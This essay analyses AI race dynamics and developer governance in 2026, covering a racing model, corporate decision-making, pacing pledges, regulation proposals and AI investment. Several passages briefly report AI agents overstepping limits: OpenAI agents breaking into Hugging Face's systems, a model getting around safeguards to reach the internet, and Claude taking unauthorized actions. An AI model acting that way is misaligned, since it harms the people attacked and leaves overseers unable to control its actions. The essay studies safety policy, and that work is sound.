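Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, measures the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

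Consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and suppose they all choose the same *s*. If one of them raises its safety by a tiny amount, it gains by that amount whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. But its chance of winning falls by that amount divided by *μ*, and each victory it loses to a rival costs it *s* × *e*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

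1/*n* = *s* × *e*/*μ*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*n* × *e*),

or *s* = 1 if that is smaller. Let *μ* be 1, so that the most capable team, if it is perfectly careful, only ties with the least capable team taking no care at all. With *e* = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and it is 80%. An extra team makes each of the others less likely to win, so their own care pays off less often, while the price of care in lost speed stays the same.

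Suppose instead that every team knows all the capabilities. If the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below the leader's *s* minus *Δ*. This is not worth doing as long as the leader's *s* is at most *Δ*/*e*, so a larger lead lets the leader be safer. Capabilities are drawn at random, and the average *Δ* is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which shrinks as the number of teams *n* grows. With *μ* and *e* both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Both figures are higher than when no team knew any capabilities. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found it surprising that information could make the race more dangerous.

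Adding a team can slightly lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability and *e* is 0.1, going from two teams to three lowers it from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable and can take more care. Low enmity and a large role for skill also reduce the risk.

The model has serious limits. It ends when the first AI appears, so it leaves out Karnofsky's second phase. It assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, although real developers' estimates differ by large factors. No team learns from another, so the leader's pace has no effect on its followers, and no team can publish a safety method that makes the others safer. The teams cannot make agreements, and no government can impose one. The model gives a reason to expect more rivals and smaller leads to reduce caution, but its percentages are not estimates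 of the real chance of a disaster.

In this model, a planner who leaves the number of rivals open, as Karnofsky does, cannot also stipulate how long everyone is willing to wait, because that depends on the number of rivals.

### Whether rivals would wait

Amodei replies to this kind of argument that competition can also spread caution, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and *Racing to the precipice* leaves it out. But the evidence is his own account, and a practice that attracts staff is easier to copy than a delay that costs revenue.

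Rivals may also agree to slow down together. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need government support. When he announced Anthropic's delay in November, OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports. The leaders of both companies now say they accept some limits in principle, but in the formula, a statement like OpenAI's adds nothing to *d* until it commits the company to wait in a particular situation.

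Others would also need a way to check that it had waited. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the postponed training run or will see the run begin. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which he regards as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If this works, it would make joint delays much more credible among American companies.

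He is more cautious about China, and argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slow by more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them. ChinaTalk argues that this leaves more room to slow down than it appears to. If American companies held back new models for another six months, their Chinese followers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. Slowing the training itself would shrink the lead, but because each further step in capability takes many times more compute, giving up even a large share of compute would shrink it less than one might expect.

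Some evidence suggests that the followers won't show much voluntary caution. ChinaTalk cites signs that Chinese companies tend to rush their models out, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. A planner should probably set *d* near zero for these companies until an agreement or a law changes it. This judgment assumes the companies' present incentives, which their own government could change.

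A longer lead may not persuade America to wait, either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing the race leads people to treat every Chinese success as a reason to postpone slowing down. If she is right, measures that lengthen *L* may not make decision-makers more cautious, and Magma's leaders could have a year's lead without feeling able to use it.

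### Why open weights cannot be recalled

Precautions before release matter much more when a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it, refuse a customer, or switch it off. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies it cannot control. Those people can remove the safeguards or keep using an old version after the developer has corrected it. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can warn people but cannot take the model back.

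For a planner, this means that one developer can decide for everyone. If five companies reach the same dangerous capability and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing its weights, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can deploy the model, so *d* is no longer one company's decision.

The measured lags are therefore also estimates of how long defenders have. After a closed model first shows that it can find and exploit some kind of security flaw, defenders have perhaps 4 to 7 months before an open model can do the same. If hospitals and other slow-moving organizations need a year to repair their systems, they have to start before a closed model shows this ability. Magma would face the same deadline for its own defensive work in the second phase.

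The case for open models is that defenders can use them too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points seem right, and whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders act. An open model may therefore do more good if defenders have first had time to prepare with a closed one.

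IAIA's power to censure or shut down projects does not extend to weights that people have already downloaded, so IAIA would have to judge a model before it is released and be able to stop the release. Existing arrangements do not do this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for checking models for cyber risks covers certain closed models and, so far, no open ones.

Companies' decisions about whether to publish their weights can be influenced. Epoch notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one, while Alibaba has moved toward closed releases and Meta has wavered. These decisions depend on commercial incentives, executives' beliefs and government strategy. A nearcast that assumes openness is fixed would miss the chance to influence them, which ends once the weights are released.

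## AI companies as divided organizations

Karnofsky writes that Magma decides to wait, as though the company were a single decision-maker. A real AI company has executives, directors, researchers, product managers and investors who want different things. The number of months it would hold back a finished system (*d*) depends on which of them prevail when the decision is made.

### Allison's three models

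The political scientist Graham Allison studied the same problem in governments. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), he explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 three times, each time with a different model of how governments act.

The rational-actor model treats a government as a person who has goals, compares the options and picks the best one. On this account, the Soviet Union sent nuclear missiles to Cuba because it had too few that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and President Kennedy answered with a naval blockade because it was firmer than a protest and safer than an attack.

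The organizational model treats a government as a set of large organizations that follow routines. Leaders can choose only among things these organizations already know how to do. For example, Soviet crews built the Cuban missile sites without camouflage, as they did at home, which a single decision-maker who wanted secrecy would hardly have done. American analysts recognized the sites in aerial photographs.

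The bargaining model treats a decision as the outcome of a contest among insiders with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy leaned at first toward an air strike, which his military chiefs wanted, while his defense secretary argued for a blockade. Kennedy chose the blockade after days of argument, and might have chosen differently with other advisers.

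Suppose Magma plans to wait six months and deploys after two. A rational-actor explanation is that its leaders learned that a rival was closer than they had thought. An organizational explanation is that its testers had a two-month procedure and nobody had designed a longer one. A bargaining explanation is that the head of product persuaded the chief executive while the head of safety had no formal right to object. The respective remedies are better information about rivals, a longer procedure written in advance, and a veto for the head of safety. Someone who writes only "Magma decides" will think of the first explanation and its remedy.

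Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that Allison understated the president's power, because a president chooses the advisers who do the bargaining. This objection applies even more to a chief executive, who can usually dismiss the head of safety.

### Who can do what

The table gives the usual position. The details differ between companies.

| Party | Levers | Limits |
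|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Assigns staff and computing power, sets launch dates, speaks for the company | The board can dismiss the chief executive, and staff can leave |
| Board | Hires and dismisses the chief executive, may block major decisions | Relies on managers for information |
| Safety staff | Test models, write risk reports, advise against a release | Often advise without deciding |
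| Researchers | Can refuse work, go public, or take their knowledge to a rival | Lose pay and shares if they leave |
| Product teams | Bring in revenue and make promises to customers | The chief executive can reassign them |
| Investors | Supply or withhold money, may hold votes | May have no formal say over safety |

Most of these levers came into conflict during OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission. On November 17 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat, but it offered jobs to both men and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors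 resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The directors formally had the final say, but they could use that power only if enough employees were willing to work for someone else. The employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

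The evidence is mixed on whether Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after the board dismissed him was a defeat for safety, as people often describe it. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors gave employees little explanation at the time, so the episode is weak evidence about what employees would do if a board showed them proof of danger.

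### Pledges, letters and pauses in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes *d* depend on the lead, *L*. If two companies are nearly tied for the lead and both follow such a rule, neither pauses, though each might have paused if it had no competitor.

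Employees pressed in the other direction. In July, some of them signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for more coordination on the speed of development. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its employees and some of its senior leadership had signed. NDTV reported that in September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down the same month. This sequence is consistent with the bargaining model, but it could also have happened if the chief executive already agreed with his staff.

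Both companies had begun to slow parts of their work by then. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Anthropic paused some training environments while it improved its monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". This resembles Allison's organizational model, since people can settle some questions by applying the written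 criteria instead of arguing about them.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet. On September 28 it halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns raised by OpenAI researchers. This is the clearest case in 2026 of staff apparently helping to stop a launch, though outsiders can't tell how much the researchers' objections mattered compared with the test results or the fear of another public incident.

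In Fortune, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called these changes a good first step, but he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Most of the pauses also lasted only weeks, while Karnofsky gave Magma 6 to 24 months.

### Amodei's essay of November 30

The six-week delay that Amodei announced in November was more deliberate. He wrote that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than Anthropic then had. The company therefore moved pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

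Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning those at the leading edge of capability. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic had released two such models earlier the same month. Smaller-scale research continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected this research to make up for part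 of the lost time.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Safety work is exempt. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.

Suppose each generation of models takes *T* days to build, and work on it can begin only once the previous model is available to help. If such a wait lasts *w* days, there can be 365/(*T* + *w*) generations a year.

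| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 14 days | 26 | 13 | 3.5 |

A delay of fourteen days hardly matters at the slower pace of development. If AI sped up development until each new generation of models took two weeks, a 90-day wait would remove most of the speed-up. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

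Amodei wants a law because he thinks that self-regulation is not enough: one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His proposal would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
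2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. A much more capable model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
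5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. Diario TI notes that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

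### OpenAI's reply and the perplexity threshold

Altman and Brockman published their statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarizes their two principles. The first is that the limits should change over time, since even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if people could not understand it. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new threshold. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They describe the September pause as having a "real competitive cost" and complain that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether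 other companies follow similar standards.

To measure the thresholds, OpenAI proposes perplexity combined with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had put the idea forward on November 22. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th word fragment that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* fragments is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

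A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a safety threshold would be a minimum value that a developer could not go below without showing stronger safeguards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the figures but points out that perplexity covers only pretraining. OpenAI's chart shows GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 at similar values, although they were released almost three years apart and later stages of training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Scores also depend on how each developer splits text into tokens, which makes them hard to compare across companies.

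The two proposals differ mainly in who decides, since Amodei wants a law and OpenAI wants standards that the companies agree on among themselves. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

### The charge of self-interest

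Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that such rules let established companies write the law and shut others out. He also objects that Amodei worries a great deal about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The second objection seems stronger, because a law that covered only frontier companies would burden Anthropic and spare a start-up like Argil, though it could deter newcomers from trying to reach the frontier.

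Some people doubted Anthropic's sincerity before the November essay. When the company raised the idea of a slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. After the November announcement, a commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover, someone inside would probably expose it, which assumes that the company is divided.

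A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, defended Anthropic as a rational actor. In his illustration, its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it and a 60% chance if a competitor does, which gives them reason to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. The argument is valid given those numbers, but executives at every leading company may believe that AI would go better if they built it, and they cannot all be right.

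On the bargaining model, Anthropic may not have the one true motive that critics and defenders both tend to look for. Some people at the company may support the delay because they fear a catastrophe, others because they want regulation that suits the company, and others because it helps with recruiting. Investors apparently did not object, since the newly listed shares rose 15.9% that day, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, but a single day's price is weak evidence of what investors would accept in a long delay.

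### When only a few insiders care

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, describes a much worse case than Magma in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). The company's leaders care little about misaligned AI, but roughly ten employees are concerned about it. These employees have some computing power and a little goodwill from colleagues, and they can carry out only measures that take few resources and do not slow anyone else down.

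Nearly everything in Magma's plan is out of these employees' reach. They cannot delay a launch, merge with a competitor or tell a government what the company knows without risking their jobs. They might be able to run an automated monitor over the company's AI agents, if it uses little computing power and rarely interrupts other people's work. A safety technique that needs no executive's approval could therefore be more useful to them than a slightly more effective one that does. A planner who is unsure which kind of company will build transformative AI should sort safety measures by whose approval they need, as well as by how well they work.

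People who take the risks seriously may also disagree about the goal. According to Lotz, some Anthropic employees believe humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Colleagues strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

### Whether division weakens commitments

The effect of division depends on what happens when insiders fail to agree. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that a policy becomes harder to change as more people have to consent. Internal division therefore helps preserve a commitment to caution if caution is the default, but weakens it if insiders have to agree to renew it.

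Suppose a delay continues only while the chief executive, the main investors and the senior researchers all accept it, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving up in any month. The chance that it lasts six months is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. If only the chief executive's patience mattered, it would be about 74%. Now suppose a launch needs the approval of three people, each with an independent 30% chance of objecting to a dangerous model. At least one of them will object about 66% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real colleagues influence each other, but as long as they don't all think alike, requiring more people to agree makes a delay less likely to last and a dangerous launch more likely to meet an objection.

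The evidence from the companies is mixed. Anthropic's leaders were able to rewrite the pause pledge when competition made it harder to keep, and OpenAI's directors could not make a dismissal last a week. Companies can also do less than they promised. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access they promised. On the other hand, researchers objected before GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved. Recruits can also put pressure on the companies they turn down, if Amodei is right that those companies adopt the practices that drew people to Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates cite a practice only because they want the job at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

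A law that made delay the default could help cautious insiders, because they would not have to win the same argument before each launch. But the people who prepare a company's legal documents may not be the people who run its training. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, and kept its own policy alongside it. He expects companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports in the same way, unless auditors could reject the reports.

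## Investment in AI and what happens if it rises or falls

Investors pay for a leading AI company's computers long before customers do. In Karnofsky's nearcast, the AI company Magma never runs short of money, and none of its rivals suddenly gets much more. Either could happen within a year or two, because a developer's position depends on decisions by investors, customers and cloud companies. Its current revenue and the revenue investors expect determine how much computing power it can order, and cloud companies build data centers based on those orders. More compute lets the developer run more experiments and train larger models, which speeds up progress. As progress gets more expensive, fewer companies can afford to stay at the frontier.

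### Current spending and revenue

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will together spend about $750 billion on AI in 2026, mostly as capital spending on data centers and chips, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion and Alphabet up to $205 billion. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle already issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

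Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the same nine months, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). By October 31 its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Figures for OpenAI are less reliable because it does not publish accounts. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was already close to $70 billion.

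Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in those nine months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $8.9 billion for the first half, so the third quarter cost almost $10 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third, and a small operating profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million. One quarter is not enough to establish a trend, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so some costs arrive before the revenue that capacity is meant to support.

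The company has promised to spend far more. By September 30 it had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to the amended prospectus for its share sale, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the total as $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030. An earlier draft of the prospectus disclosed at least $518 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of that sum, or would owe it whether or not it used the computers.

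Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19. It and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia at $10 billion each, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. Anthropic expected to receive about $104.8 billion from the two sales after costs. At that price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims.

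The sale succeeded in a nervous market. Alphabet had lost nearly $500 billion of its value in one day in late October, although it kept its spending plans. Prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion early that month, but some were considering $1.1 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. AI spending has so far continued despite investors' doubts.

### What remains if spending goes flat

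The compute that goes into the largest training runs grows each year by

growth in compute = growth in spending × gain in compute per dollar.

Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, and that a dollar buys 30% to 40% more computing power each year. If the gain per dollar was 40%, spending on training must have grown about 3.6-fold a year. The table applies the formula to slower growth.

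| Spending on training, each year | Compute, each year | Time to reach ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.6 times (recent trend) | 5 times | 17 months |
| Grows 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 3 years |
| Stays flat | 1.4 times | 7 years |
| Halves | 0.7 times | Never |

If spending stays flat, compute grows by 40% a year instead of the earlier 400%, so growth that used to take one year takes nearly five. The second row is more likely. If Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027 is right, the cloud companies' total spending will grow about 1.6 times, and training budgets cannot grow much faster than that for long unless they take a larger share of the total.

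Developers have some room to shift that share. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least 66% of Anthropic's first-half compute spending went on training, research and internal use. If the company had moved all the compute serving its customers to research, research compute would have risen by half at most, which is about three months of growth at the old rate. The company would also have lost the revenue from those customers.

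Progress also comes from better methods. Epoch has estimated that these cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year. If that continued, useful compute would grow about fourfold a year with flat spending, compared with fifteenfold on the old trend. On a log scale, that is a little over half the old pace. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also use compute, so the fourfold figure is probably too high.

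The formula also assumes that the price of compute doesn't depend on spending. In a slump, chip makers with unsold stock might cut prices, so a fixed budget would buy more compute. In a boom, the opposite could happen.

Because developers order capacity so far ahead, a fall in investment today would barely change the compute available over the next year. This supports Karnofsky's assumption if transformative AI is only a year away. A drop in orders for new data centers could also give planners at least a year's notice of slower growth, if suppliers deliver the capacity already ordered. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that if they lose it "contracted capacity may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

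### Who expects a slowdown

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a computer rewards its successes, is becoming more expensive to scale up. Developers could multiply the compute for this stage cheaply while it was a small part of the total. A tenfold increase adds 9% to the training budget if the stage takes up 1% of it, but makes the budget 5.5 times as large if the stage takes up half. Ord has also argued that many recent gains come from letting models work longer on each question, which costs money every time someone uses them.

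A 2025 Epoch report concluded that AI developers could probably continue scaling up until 2030, despite limits on electricity and other inputs. An Epoch essay from the same year argued that growth in compute would slow because larger data centers take longer to build and because investors want to see what one generation earns before they pay for the next. The two views are compatible, since growth can slow and still be very fast.

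The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research, and better methods to arrive faster as a result, even if compute grows more slowly. Anthropic seems to be counting on something similar. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus (Form S-1) as describing a business plan built on using AI to improve AI, without which the company thinks it would lose to its rivals.

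The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems that do research need more computing power to be useful. If progress is limited by ideas, thousands of these systems could sustain it with flat spending, but if it is limited by experiments, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. This is unsettled, so a planner can reasonably expect growth in compute to slow within a few years without being confident that progress in capabilities will slow too.

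### A boom

More money makes it easier for rivals to stay close to Magma. OpenAI was reportedly raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion while Anthropic prepared its listing. If a rival can spend enough to move from five months behind Magma to three, its *L* falls by two and Magma may be able to delay for two months less.

A boom also makes waiting more expensive. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in October, which adds about $0.83 billion to monthly revenue. Suppose a six-month delay stopped growth at that pace but lost no existing customers. Anthropic would forgo $0.83 billion in the first month, twice that in the second, and about $17.5 billion in all. In a market that wasn't growing, the same delay would cost nothing by this measure. Rivals that would wait in a quiet year may be unwilling to wait in a boom, so *d* could fall along with *L*.

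Newcomers may still find it hard to enter. If spending on training grows 3.6-fold each year, it grows thirteenfold in two years, and a company whose funds grow only tenfold in that time falls behind. More money also can't immediately increase the supply of chips. Anthropic says that future demand will probably exceed supply and that compute availability will be the main limit. Under those conditions, the richest companies can outbid everyone else.

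A developer can even strengthen a rival by selling it computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for computing power into 2029. CNA reports that an earlier version of the deal was largely cancelable at 90 days' notice. A boom is therefore more likely to narrow the gap between several rich rivals than to bring in many start-ups, though even one extra developer near the front matters if it is careless.

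### A bust

A bust would begin with the mismatch between income and obligations. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use and can stop when they like, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash and at risk of default. Five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and Meta, one of its largest customers, has been looking for ways to use Claude less.

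Trouble could spread because the companies finance one another. Of the seven that bought the $26 billion of shares, some sell chips to Anthropic and others rent it computers. If Anthropic's revenue fell, they could lose sales while their shares in it lost value, and they might cut their own building plans. According to *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026), AI companies account for nearly three quarters of this year's gains in the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

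Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz, and the November sales should add $104.8 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver everything. Without any revenue, the cash would cover those deals for more than two years, ignoring salaries and other costs. A six-month delay would therefore not ruin the company, but a slump lasting several years could, because some of its obligations run until 2036.

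A bust would both help and harm Magma. Slower progress would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Rivals might merge or fail, and the model in *Racing to the precipice* suggests that teams usually take more care when there are fewer of them. Magma might also find it easier to arrange the mergers that Karnofsky recommends, since a rival that refuses a merger while its value is doubling every year might accept one when it cannot pay its suppliers.

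But fewer rivals do not guarantee a longer lead. Suppose progress at the frontier slows to a fifth of its old speed, while a follower six months behind keeps moving at the old speed by learning from published work and buying chips cheaply. The follower would catch up in seven and a half months. Customers also have reason to switch to cheaper models in a slump. Khaleej Times cites a survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models as AI costs exceeded their budgets.

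Safety teams could also lose money early. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, and that the company calls the returns on its safety spending unclear. If a company with the same split has 100 units of research compute and must cut 20, a proportional cut reduces safety work from 6 units to 4.8 and other research from 94 to 75.2. Keeping all 6 units of safety work would leave 74 for other research, less than 2% below what a proportional cut would leave, so whether safety work survives a bust depends less on the money than on who decides the cuts.

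A bankrupt developer's models and staff might go to a less careful buyer. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders) proposes turning failed AI companies into public laboratories, and if the government did this, they would go to the state. Magma's plan covers theft of its weights but not their sale by creditors. A company could prepare by arranging who would hold its most dangerous models if it failed.

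### What public shareholders change

Anthropic's new shareholders cannot vote its leaders out. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance, elects three of the seven directors. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that other shareholders, including the founders, elect three more, and that the trust nominates the seventh with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh a public purpose against profit. This gives them better legal protection for a costly delay than an ordinary company's board would have.

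Shareholders who want more caution are not much better placed. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the case. At Anthropic's size, a stake that large would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

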